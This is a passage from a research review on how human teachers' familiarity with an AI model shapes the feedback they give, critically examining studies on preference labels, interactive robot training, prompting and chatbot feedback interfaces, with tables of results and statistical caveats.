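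Many tasks have no reward against which to check trainers' feedback, so Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, judge trainers by whether they agree with the group. The software combines the trainers' answers into one, giving more weight to trainers with higher trust scores. It then raises the score of each trainer who agreed with the combined answer and lowers the score of each who disagreed, with larger changes when the combined answer is more certain.

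The agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When trainers were right 70% of the time on average, training with five of them brought the agent about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with around 70% for a single trainer. Some of that gain comes from having five opinions. A separate test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions better isolates the effect of the weighting. The weighting was usually more accurate than a plain majority vote, and its advantage grew as trainers differed more in reliability. When all trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time, plain voting was slightly better.

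In both sets of simulations, teachers made mistakes independently. If five teachers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all five are wrong about the same 20% of situations, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding teachers who are wrong about those same situations does not help.

The method of Guo and colleagues can make such a gap harder to correct. Suppose the software rates each of five teachers as 80% reliable, and all five approve of putting the cast-iron pan in the dishwasher. The Bayesian part of the method then calculates a 99.9% probability that they are right. The software raises all five reliability ratings and will almost never request feedback on that action again, because the chance of a second query falls as confidence rises. If one of the five knows about cast iron and objects, the method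 still calculates a 98% probability that the other four are right, and it lowers the dissenter's rating even though the dissenter is correct. Comparing the feedback with a task reward, as in the method of Yamagata and colleagues, could expose the error, but only if rust lowers the reward.

Real experts can share the same gaps. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked mathematics teachers and educational researchers to predict which problems students would find hard. The predictions differed systematically from students' results but closely matched the view implicit in textbooks. A vote among these experts would have confirmed the mistake, which Nathan and Koedinger found only by comparing the predictions with students' own work.

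## How does knowing the model change the feedback?

Someone who cooks pasta every day can still give poor feedback to a kitchen robot. Suppose the robot carries a pot of pasta and boiling water to the sink without spilling any. A cook might approve, because cooks do the same. An engineer who knows that the robot drops one heavy object in twenty would rather it scooped the pasta out with a ladle.

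The engineer is familiar with the model. This familiarity can affect what a teacher expects of an agent, how they explain its failures, and how they word corrections. Researchers have studied all three effects, but mostly by giving people information about a system or changing its interface, and rarely by comparing people who already know a model with people who do not.

### Expecting too much or too little of the agent

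Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often relies on people's choices between two clips of an agent's behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that these choices depend on what people believe the agent can do. Earlier formulas left these beliefs out. One assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip, and another that they judge each action by what a perfect agent could achieve. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent with the agent as the teacher imagines it.

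Their formula uses the advantage of an action, A. This is the total reward to expect after the action, minus the total reward to expect from the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. For a clip σ, the teacher's judgement is

B(σ) = Σ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, and γ gives later steps less weight. The teacher calculates A for the agent as he or she imagines it. The probability of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ is then

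P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(α · B(σ₁)) / [exp(α · B(σ₁)) + exp(α · B(σ₂))]

α sets how reliably the teacher's choice follows their judgement, like β in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's model of uneven expertise. However high α is, a wrong belief about the agent can lead the teacher to make the same mistake every time.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from the edge. In the clips, the car completes both drives safely. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the long road 8, and falling off the cliff −100. For a perfect driver, the cliff road is better by 2 points. If the car falls off 5% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the long road is better by 3.5 points. With α = 1 and the choice of road treated as a single action, a teacher who imagines a perfect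 driver prefers the cliff road 88% of the time, while a teacher who knows about the 5% risk prefers it 3% of the time. With these values, the long road is better whenever the risk of a fall exceeds 1.8%.

A teacher who assumes the agent is perfect can therefore give worse training labels if, after training, the agent still makes mistakes that are frequent or serious enough to change which option is better. The label "cliff road" is correct for the drive in the clip. But the agent learns from the label to take the cliff road, and it may not repeat the drive exactly. Even if it does, it still has to drive well after the clip ends.

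### How much can a wrong belief cost?

Dandekar and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage. They define an ideal belief as one that leads to the best agent that training can produce from a given set of clips. Nobody can calculate this belief in practice, and they use it only as a reference point. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's estimate of one action's value in one situation and the ideal estimate. If J is the total reward an agent can expect, then

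J(agent trained by this teacher) ≥ J(best trainable agent) − δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 2 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 200, in the worst case where the agent spends all its time in the situation the teacher misjudged. A tighter bound multiplies this maximum by the share of time the agent spends there, with later steps again counting for less. If that share is 1%, the loss is at most 2. The error causes no loss unless it changes which action the teacher ranks highest.

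The proof assumes single-step clips, noise-free labels, and an agent that learns each situation separately. Neural networks do not meet the last condition, because learning about one situation also changes their behaviour in others. The final step also requires the ideal belief to match the true values of the trained agent's actions, which the definition does not guarantee. The bound is more useful for showing where a wrong belief matters, which is in situations the agent often meets, than for predicting the size of a loss.

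To measure losses, Dandekar and colleagues simulated teachers in a 49-cell grid with one goal and two cliff cells. They made the agent imperfect by having it sometimes move at random. A program used the formula to label pairs drawn from 100 random walks, based on the simulated teacher's belief about how often the agent would move at random. The table gives the average reward after training, where higher is better.

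| Teacher's belief about random moves | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% random | Agent: 30% random | Agent: 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the teacher's belief about them was correct. The exception, which moved at random 10% of the time, did better with a teacher who believed it was perfect. For the agent with 30% random moves, the advantage of a correct belief was only 0.37, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

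The results also do not improve steadily as the teacher's belief gets closer to the truth. The agent that made 50% of its moves at random did worst with the teacher who believed the figure was 10%, even worse than with the teacher who believed the agent was perfect. Dandekar and colleagues emphasise the danger of expecting too much, which made this agent lose up to 3.55 points. However, a perfect agent lost up to 6.21 points when the teacher expected too little. A teacher who has seen many failures could therefore also do harm by being too cautious.

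### Do people's beliefs change their labels?

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people take an agent's abilities into account. They showed participants 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair saved time while the other drove more cautiously. In one pair, one car overtook a slow vehicle while the other stayed behind it.

Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw no video. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of those to leave 46 in each group.

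People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each of these groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others (p = 0.229 and p = 0.847).

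The crash could have reminded people that driving is dangerous without changing their opinion of this car. To check, the researchers asked the groups that saw a video which skills the car still needed, and had GPT-4 rate the safety sentiment of the answers. Ratings were lower in the group that saw the crash, so the video probably affected beliefs about the car. The analysis used only answers that participants marked as extremely confident, so it is unclear how beliefs affect less certain judgements.

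This experiment is good evidence that a short video can change people's labels. It did not compare experts with novices, and nobody trained a car on the labels, so it does not show how much an agent would improve if its teachers knew it well.

Given this result, Dandekar and colleagues recommend an easy remedy, which is to show teachers samples of the agent's current behaviour before they give feedback. The samples have to be representative, because leaving out failures would bias the labels towards risky behaviour.

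### Feedback depends on what the agent did before

A teacher who knows an agent's history can also recognise progress. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. After each step the dog took, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

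The dogs' behaviour was pre-programmed. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog took a detour around them and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. All three made the same first step, and the researchers compared the feedback for it.

This step received an average of +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The first average differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. All participants had the same task and the same instructions about the best route, so differences in task familiarity are unlikely to explain the result.

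MacGlashan and colleagues explain the pattern using the advantage of an action, the same quantity that Dandekar and colleagues later used. Suppose the forbidden route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that usually takes the forbidden route and −4 for a dog that usually takes the best one. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage is 0. People punished that dog too, so advantage does not fully explain their feedback. They may have been reacting to the dog's failure to improve.

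MacGlashan and colleagues measure advantage against the agent's current behavior, while Dandekar and colleagues measure it against the behavior the teacher imagines, ideally how the agent will behave after training. A teacher may therefore have reason to approve of a clumsy step because it is progress, but also reason to reject it because the agent will soon be able to do better.

Whether this knowledge helps depends on how the algorithm interprets feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, the forerunner of Deep COACH, to treat feedback as a judgment of improvement. TAMER, the key-press method of Knox and Stone, treats it as a fixed rating of an action. From their work with a robot, MacGlashan and colleagues report that a TAMER agent can unlearn a good action if the trainer praises it less as the agent masters it. Software that weights teachers by reliability could make a similar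 mistake by lowering the rating of a teacher who first praised the detour and later punished it.

An engineer who remembers last week's version of an agent may praise a detour that a newcomer criticises, even if both know the best route, because the newcomer has no earlier behaviour to compare it with. Participants in the dog experiment got this knowledge of earlier behaviour from the researchers.

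### Working out why the agent failed

When a household agent leaves a wet cast-iron pan in the sink, the cause may be missing knowledge about rust, an instruction lost in a long conversation, or a command that the environment does not recognise. A teacher who thinks the agent lacks knowledge will explain rust, which does not help if the command was the problem. Teachers need some understanding of how the agent works to identify the cause.

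Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested in *Tell Me More?* whether such understanding can be taught and whether it helps. Their 62 participants used a music recommender that played songs by artists similar to one the user chose. Users could correct it by rating songs, explaining what was wrong with a song or setting general rules, such as never to play music from the 1980s. Only one participant reported prior familiarity with computer science.

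All participants had a 15-minute lesson on how to use the program. Thirty of them, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how it worked inside, including how it measured the similarity of artists and where it got its descriptions of them. Participants then answered six questions about how best to correct the recommender in a given situation, used it at home and answered the questions again on the fifth day. The researchers scored correctness and confidence to measure how sound each person's mental model (their internal picture of how the system worked) was.

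The group that received the extra lesson had significantly higher scores on the first day and on the last. The other 32 participants did not improve significantly over the five days, but their average confidence in their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. A person who has used a system for some time may therefore feel familiar with it without understanding it. Questionnaires that ask teachers how well they know a model could miss the difference.

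The evidence that sounder mental models led to better corrections is weak. Participants with sounder models were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists (p = 0.272), and neither were those who had received the extra lesson (p = 0.129). Participants whose scores rose most during the study were more likely to say that correcting the program had been worth the effort (p = 0.041). But improvement explained only 7% of the variation in these answers, and its link with satisfaction was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

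Kulesza and colleagues suggest that better understanding made people more effective at correcting the program. The reverse is also possible, since people can learn from corrections that happen to work. The researchers counter that improvement correlated with more corrections and checks only in the group with the extra lesson (r = 0.39, versus 0.01 in the other group). However, with groups of this size, a standard test finds no significant difference between the two correlations (p ≈ 0.13).

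The outcomes are also hard to interpret because there is no correct choice of music. The researchers relied on users' opinions of the result and counts of their actions, and some users wanted songs that the library did not contain. A household task with a clear goal would be a stronger test of whether a better diagnosis leads to a better correction.

The lesson may also have changed people's attitude to correcting the system. Confidence with computers rose for 22 of the 30 people who received the lesson and for 16 of the 32 who did not. Those who received it did not report more mental effort than the others. People who fear that their feedback will make an agent worse may give less of it, so familiarity with the model could affect the amount of feedback as well as its quality.

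### Choosing words that the agent will follow

A correct diagnosis helps only if the agent can use the teacher's message. The music recommender, for example, responded better to a specific term like "Merseybeat" than to a broad one like "oldies". A user who loved 1960s music but did not know that specific terms worked better could easily choose "oldies".

Wording was a widespread problem with early language models. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise write prompts, the instructions a language model receives before it acts. Even those with technical skills struggled to turn their goals into prompts that worked. The study is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved greatly since May 2023. Prompts also differ from feedback, which people give after seeing what the model did.

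*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) helps separate the effect of wording from that of task familiarity. In the study, 120 beginning programmers at three institutions wrote and edited prompts for a code-generating model. The problems suited the students' level, and software checked the model's answers. The students still struggled, so knowing the subject and knowing that an answer was wrong were not enough for them to word their prompts well. But describing a programming problem can be harder than solving it, so some students might also have had trouble explaining it to a person.

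More recently, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied feedback to chatbots in *Feedback by Design*. Earlier research had found that only about 4% of roughly a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". To find out why, they interviewed 16 people. Eleven, from technology companies and universities, regularly used chatbots for complex tasks. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience of such tasks.

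Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers, each with a cause on both sides of the conversation:

| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the goal | Gives up or starts a new conversation |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Accepts answers without checking them |
| Communication | Apologises, but asks no clarifying questions | Gives vague instructions |
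| Informativeness | Leaves things out or changes too much | Writes little more than "try again" |

The interviews suggest that experience helps people find ways around these problems. Some experienced users divided a task into smaller steps, and one gave coding assistants instructions for individual files because the assistants changed too much when given broader requests. The inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and several did not know that they could give feedback. However, there were only five inexperienced users, and their jobs and education may partly explain the difference. Experience did not guarantee good feedback either. Many of the regular users admitted that they often just repeated the request because it was easier.

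Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface meant to lower the barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or ask the model to explain how it had interpreted their feedback. They could also open a panel where the model generated questions to help make a vague complaint more specific. Another tool checked a message against OpenAI's prompting advice before the user sent it. These last two tools gave users some of an expert teacher's knowledge of how to word feedback.

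Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT for writing tasks that drew on their own experience. With FeedbackGPT, 58% of feedback messages referred to the user's goal, up from 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% said what to change, up from 66%. Messages were also more than twice as long. FeedbackGPT added highlighted passages to messages, which may explain some of these gains. The share of clearly expressed messages rose from 78% to 85%, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.463). Participants still sent requests such as "Need one more version".

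Better feedback did not measurably improve the texts, whose quality participants rated at 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT. A study with twenty people could easily miss a modest improvement, and independent judges might have noticed differences that the users did not. Nine of the twenty also felt that they still carried the burden of giving the right feedback.

All participants in this second study were already familiar with chatbots, so it shows how an interface can help experienced users. Novices might gain more because they have more to learn about wording, or less because the extra tools are also unfamiliar. FeedbackGPT also ran mainly on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer model may need less help to interpret a vague request.

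### When the model is replaced

Familiarity with the task often stays useful for years, while familiarity with the model can become outdated as soon as the model is replaced. Cast iron will still rust in a dishwasher after the household agent receives a new language model, but the new model may have different abilities, fail for different reasons and respond to different wording. In the example from Klissarov and colleagues, two commercial models reacted differently to "be concise", so a teacher who moved from one to the other could be surprised by the response. A teacher who had learned to ask for a rewrite in two sentences would lose nothing by continuing to do so with the other model, but other habits can do harm.

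A teacher might learn from an old agent to expect random moves 30% of the time, then teach a new agent that makes none. In the grid simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent with such a teacher reaches a reward of 1.71, compared with 7.92 under a teacher who believes it is perfect, so a newcomer who naively trusts the agent would teach it better. None of the experiments described here followed real teachers through a change of model, so we don't know how quickly people adjust. Users whom Kulesza and colleagues left without an explanation still grew more confident, which suggests that more practice alone may not correct a wrong idea.

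A teacher's knowledge of the model can also become outdated during a single experiment, since training is meant to change the agent. An opinion formed in the first hour may be wrong by the fifth. An author who watches every run can keep up with these changes, but a recruit who returns after a week may need to see some of the agent's recent attempts before giving feedback again.

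## How large is the measured difference between teachers?

Measuring familiarity bias directly would require expert teachers and target users to train copies of the same agent on the same tasks with the same method. Most available human studies make other comparisons, such as between people who turned out to teach well and those who did not, or between people and a program. Their results still suggest how much the teacher can affect an outcome.

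### Thirty-five people teach five robots

Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, had 35 people teach simulated robots by typing messages in a chat window. Google's language model PaLM 2 generated a short program in response to each message. The program defined rewards, such as one for bringing an apple close to the left gripper, and a controller chose movements to maximize them. The user watched the robot and typed a correction if needed. After at most seven rounds, the user marked the session as a success or a failure.

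None of the users was a researcher or engineer, and none knew the language model or the robot code. They rated their familiarity with machine learning from 1 to 5: 15 people chose 1, 11 chose 2 and three chose 3. But they practised with every robot in pilot sessions and then taught about ten sessions a day, so they soon had more experience than someone who has just bought a robot. The researchers also told them to describe the robot's behaviour in everyday language rather than give technical feedback. This probably narrowed the differences between users, because about half had a technical education but could make little use of it.

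The 78 tasks ranged from making a robot dog sit to inserting a plug with a three-fingered hand. Liang and colleagues used 51 tasks for training and kept 27 for testing. They first collected sessions with the original PaLM 2, then used 299 successful ones to train two new versions:

- LMPC-Rollouts learned to predict the rest of a successful session, including the user's next messages. At each turn it generates eight possible continuations and gives the first response from the one that reaches success in the fewest turns. This borrows from model predictive control, a technique in which software simulates several futures, takes the first step of the best one and then plans again.
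- LMPC-Skip learned to write the final, successful program straight away.

In the tests, software picked a model at random for each session without telling the user which. Users therefore could not try harder with a method they favoured, which removes one of the main risks of using people who are familiar with the study. The table shows the results on the 27 unseen tasks, with the last column calculated from the others.

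| Model | Success overall | Success at the first response | Success after feedback | Share of failed first responses that feedback repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 27% |
| PaLM 2 with similar examples in its context | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 33% |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 31% |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 48% |

LMPC-Rollouts raised success by 26.9 points, but 17.3 of those points came from better first responses, before the user had corrected anything. It also made better use of corrections. When its first response failed, users eventually succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the original model. The tasks that remain after a first failure differ between models, so this comparison is approximate.

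The median number of sessions for each combination of model and task was four. If every task had four, each model's result on unseen tasks would be based on about 108 sessions, and a 95% interval for the gain would run from roughly 14 to 40 points. That interval is well above zero, but it is too wide to give a precise estimate of the improvement.

### Did the users simply get better at teaching?

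Practice could have produced part of the gain, because the users had taught for some time before they used the new models. Liang and colleagues tested the new models on the same days, so practice cannot easily explain the differences between them. To check whether practice affected the comparison with the original model, they compared each user's results with that model in the first and second halves of the experiments. The average change was −0.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.3%. Thirteen users also rated mental demand, effort, performance and frustration on their first and last days, and none of these ratings changed significantly.

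The same check offers a rough estimate of how much the users differed from one another. Results from the two halves had a correlation of 0.87. If this is a correlation across users, and users varied equally in both halves, the standard deviation between users, s, follows from the standard deviation of the change:

9.3 = s · √(2 × (1 − 0.87)), so s ≈ 18 percentage points

Two users picked at random would then differ by about 20 points on average, which is not far below the gain from retraining the model. The users all lacked special knowledge of the model, had the same practice sessions and followed the same instructions. A study with three or four teachers could therefore report very different success rates depending on whom it recruited, even if none was an expert.

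### The most successful users

Liang and colleagues identified "top users" by scoring each user's results on the training tasks. The difficulty of a task, d, is the average failure rate of the people who taught it. A user's score is the average of d × s over the tasks the user taught, where s is the user's success rate on a task. Someone who succeeds half the time on a task with an 80% failure rate gets 0.4 for it, while someone who always succeeds on a task with a 10% failure rate gets 0.1.

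This rewards people for managing hard tasks, but the score also depends on luck, because software assigned the tasks at random and a user who received only easy ones could not score highly. The ten top users covered only 11 of the training tasks between them. They made up 29% of the users but supplied 10.7% of the training data, or about 32 of the 299 successful sessions if that share refers to sessions. That would be about three successful sessions per person, few enough that chance may have strongly affected their scores.

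People picked for unusually good results tend to do less well the next time because those results were partly luck, an effect called regression to the mean. Liang and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the top users based on training tasks and comparing the groups on unseen tasks. But some of the top users were probably ordinary teachers who had been lucky, which would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

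On unseen tasks, LMPC-Rollouts raised success by 26.3 points for the top users and 18.9 points for the others, while LMPC-Skip raised it by 15.1 and 14.2 points. Both groups did better with LMPC-Rollouts, but its lead over LMPC-Skip was 11.2 points with the top users and 4.7 points with the others. If the numbers are reliable, this difference is a teacher-by-method interaction. A researcher who recruited only people like the top users would have reported more than twice the advantage found with the others.

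The difference between the two groups may not be real. The group results have no reported measure of uncertainty. If the top users taught 10/35 of the estimated 108 sessions per model, the 7.4-point difference between the groups' gains from LMPC-Rollouts has a margin of error of about 28 points. The group results also fit poorly with the overall gain of 26.9 points. If the two groups used each model about equally often, the overall gain should lie between the groups' gains of 18.9 and 26.3 points, but it is higher than both. The researchers may have averaged over users instead of sessions.

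### Learning from the top users

During training, each session carried a label for its teacher, and all the top users shared the label "top-user". In the tests, the model always received this label, no matter who was typing. Liang and colleagues tested the model without the label on two of the five robots.

| Training without the label | LMPC-Rollouts, unseen tasks | LMPC-Skip, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
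| Sessions from all users | −10.5 points | −26.1 points |
| Sessions from top users only | −21.7 points | −13.6 points |

Labeling the sessions that came from top users clearly helped the model, and everyone who later taught the robots benefited. For LMPC-Rollouts, discarding the other users' sessions reduced performance more than removing the label did. A company that retrained its agent only on its best teachers' feedback could lose performance in the same way, although having less data probably explains much of the loss.

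The label's meaning is less clear. Top users had, by definition, succeeded on hard tasks, and the training set contained only successful sessions. The label may therefore have steered the model towards good programs for hard tasks, regardless of what the users wrote.

To compare how top users and other users taught, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 classify messages by whether they were detailed, quantitative, kind or about the code. Both groups gave detailed feedback, but top users were kinder and used fewer numbers. The researchers call these findings preliminary. They counted a session as quantitative if any message in it was, and failed sessions were about twice as long as successful ones, so less successful users had more chances to mention a number.

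Many top users said they began with short, simple instructions and added detail only if the robot did something wrong. One, who had no special knowledge of language models at the start, compared the robot to a toddler who knows terms from a university physics textbook. This user had become familiar with the model through practice. If other top users had learned similar things, familiarity may partly explain their success, but the study did not test what users knew about the model.

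Another possible explanation is that some users were more lenient. Users decided for themselves whether a session had succeeded, so a lenient person would have a higher success rate than a strict one with the same robot. Liang and colleagues found groups of messages in which the other users seemed more pessimistic and rated responses as bad. Leniency is probably a stable trait, so it could help explain why users' results were so similar in the two halves of the experiments. An independent judge would have shown how much of the difference came from teaching.

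The study is better evidence of how much users vary than of what expertise adds, because it selected the top users by their results rather than their prior knowledge, and nobody in either group reported high familiarity with machine learning. It also used PaLM 2, a model from 2023. A current model would probably succeed more often on its first response, leaving teachers less to correct.

### How consistent is one teacher?

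If people often disagree with their own earlier feedback, two groups can give different feedback even if they know the same amount. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested for such disagreement in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, where 90 online workers watched a robot arm try to press a button. Half rated each three-second clip as good or bad, and half scored it from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, the workers saw the same 100 again without any announcement.

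People who rated each clip twice as good or bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. With scores from 0 to 10, only 25.2% of the answers matched exactly, though 77.7% were within two points. If a person has a fixed opinion of each clip and sometimes clicks the wrong button, independently each time, 76.3% agreement implies that about 14% of the answers are slips. In the robot simulations by Najar and colleagues, even a 10% error rate slowed learning considerably.

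Carelessness is one possible cause, but people may also have changed their standards as they got used to the robot. Between the two rounds, 74 of the 90 people changed their average rating by more than a twentieth of the scale, and most of them became more generous. If familiarity caused this shift, it can change feedback within half an hour, even for a task as simple as pressing a button.

Workers also differed from each other. On average, the ratings of a worker who chose between good and bad differed significantly from those of 26 of the 44 others in the same group, and the ratings of a worker who gave scores differed significantly from those of 37 of the 44 others in theirs. Someone comparing one expert with one novice could easily mistake an ordinary difference between two people for an effect of expertise.

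### A method can reduce the difference

The gap between teachers also depends on what the method asks them to do. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of training a simulated robot arm with a gamepad. The 12 participants were untrained and had five minutes to get used to the controls. The robot started from ten demonstrations, and a participant then supervised it for 100 attempts, which took about 20 minutes.

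With two of the methods, HG-DAgger and IWR, participants could take over and steer the robot when it went wrong. HG-DAgger learns only from the corrected parts of an attempt. IWR also learns from the parts the person left alone, which assumes that people correct every mistake. The researchers' own method, CEILing, adds a button for marking behaviour as bad. The robot then ignores that part, so people can keep it from learning a mistake they see but cannot steer out of.

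The table gives the average success rate after training and the standard deviation across users.

| Task | HG-DAgger | IWR | CEILing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 74% ± 18 | 88% ± 8 | 92% ± 6 |
| Push a button | 80% ± 15 | 92% ± 6 | 94% ± 5 |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 71% ± 13 | 80% ± 12 | 91% ± 10 |
| Unplug a charger | 66% ± 18 | 81% ± 12 | 90% ± 11 |

CEILing had the highest average and the smallest spread on every task. Success did not depend on how many corrections people made. Chisari and colleagues attribute success to the quality of the feedback and report that less proficient users benefited more from being able to mark bad behaviour.

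If that is true, a study with expert teachers would make CEILing look less useful than it is. A person who can steer the robot out of any mistake rarely needs the button, so the study might find little difference between CEILing and IWR. Familiarity bias would then be negative, because the button would help target users more than it helped the people in the study.

The evidence that less proficient users gain more from CEILing is weaker than it appears. The researchers judge proficiency from the same results they use to measure the gain, in a chart comparing each user's success with IWR and with CEILing. A user who had bad luck with IWR would therefore look less proficient and appear to gain more from CEILing. Users who already succeeded more than 90% of the time had little room to improve. At most five users taught each task, and random variation in the training adds to the differences between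 them. The study had no expert group, so it cannot show how skilled operators would have ranked the methods.

### People compared with a program

When each teacher trains a separate agent, the teachers see different behaviour, because each agent learns from its own teacher's feedback. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues avoided this by having everyone judge the same recordings of Pac-Man, a game in which a character collects food in a maze while avoiding a ghost. The 26 teachers, volunteers from a university campus, had played the game for five minutes and practised giving feedback. They pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one.

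The researchers compared them with a program that had learned one strategy that always wins. The program gave positive feedback on actions that matched its strategy, negative feedback on those that did not, and none in situations it had never encountered. An agent then used each set of feedback while it learned from the game's own reward. The table shows the agent's average score over 1,000 games.

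| Teacher | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People, with open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People who heard that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People who heard that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers' judgements improved the score by 36 and 59 points in the two mazes, while the program's improved it by 18 points in each. The program had perfect knowledge of one way to win but rejected other good moves, whereas people accepted several strategies. The program's behaviour resembles that of the future teachers in the study by Van Dooren and colleagues who preferred algebra in students' solutions. The result suggests that a teacher with a single correct answer in mind can be less helpful than one with a looser understanding of the task.

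Cederborg and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from hundreds of learning runs, although only 26 people supplied the feedback. Even if all the variation between runs came from differences between people, the volunteers' averages would be uncertain by only about 6 points in the first maze and 23 in the second, less than their advantages of 18 and 41 points over the program. But the volunteers were compared with only one program, and a program with a different winning strategy might have done better or worse.

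The instructions mattered almost as much as the teacher. When teachers heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, the agent's score fell by 15 and 42 points, which removed nearly all of the teachers' advantage over the program. The score changed much less when they heard that silence would count as criticism. Each of these groups had 13 people, who judged mirror images of games they had already seen, so the situations were equivalent. Two studies with similar teachers could therefore reach different results if their instructions differed by one sentence.

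### Studies with newer language models

Two recent studies of how people can guide language models better each recruited only experts or only non-experts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, worked with non-experts who want a website but cannot write a professional description of it. Their system divides the job into small decisions and asks users to choose between or rank options. Users can also say that they do not know or do not care. The system then writes a requirements document, and a judge counts how many of the intended requirements it meets.

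With GPT-5 and simulated users, 67.0% of requirements were met, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation. The test with a real user involved one hired non-expert and ten websites. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but a test with one person cannot measure how much users vary.

Zhou and colleagues say their system lets non-experts produce expert-level documents. They base their evaluation on "sandwiching", a type of experiment that measures the gap between a model's performance under non-expert and expert supervision. In their version, however, the expert evaluates the document instead of supervising the model. The main results therefore show how closely the documents match a target, but not how well an expert would have done with the same system. An expert might also have met only 70% of the requirements, or nearly all of them.

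The 15 participants in *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) knew the task well. All had written at least one scientific paper in English, and they corrected a language model's summaries of papers they knew. They tried sending comments, editing the summary directly and letting the model continue from the edit, and combining the two methods. They rated direct editing better than comments on all five qualities they assessed, including satisfaction and fatigue, and they gave the combination the best ratings.

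People without this knowledge might rank the methods differently. Participants said that direct editing was less useful when they did not know how to fix a passage, and that comments worked well when they knew the direction but not the exact words. A newcomer to the subject would be in that position much more often. But in a separate test with a program as the teacher, direct editing still beat comments when the feedback identified an error without correcting it. Choi and colleagues call for studies with other kinds of participants, which could show whether the ranking depends on the teacher.

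### The differences side by side

Individual teachers often differ greatly, but few of the studies show that prior knowledge caused the differences. The driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues and the music experiment by Kulesza and colleagues are the best designed to test this, because both gave only some participants information about the model and compared them with the rest. Neither measured how well agents performed after each group trained them. Studies that did measure performance mostly compared people whose knowledge was similar or unknown, so the differences in the table cannot be averaged into one estimate of familiarity bias.

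| Comparison | Difference in familiarity | Outcome | Size of difference | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues: 10 top users and 25 others | Unknown; selected by results | Gain in success on unseen tasks | 7.4 points with LMPC-Rollouts, 0.9 with LMPC-Skip | Not reported; roughly ±28 points for LMPC-Rollouts |
| Chisari and colleagues: untrained users with each other | None known; all had five minutes of practice | Success after training | Standard deviation of 5 to 11 points with CEILing, 13 to 18 with HG-DAgger | At most five users per task |
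| Cederborg and colleagues: 26 people and a program | Task: the program knew one winning strategy | Average game score | People better by 18 and 41 points | About ±6 and ±23 at most for the people; only one program |
| Chhibber and Law: 60 online workers with each other | None had built the system; background had no significant effect | Accuracy of the chatbot | About 60 points between the most and least successful | The extremes of 60 people, so partly chance |
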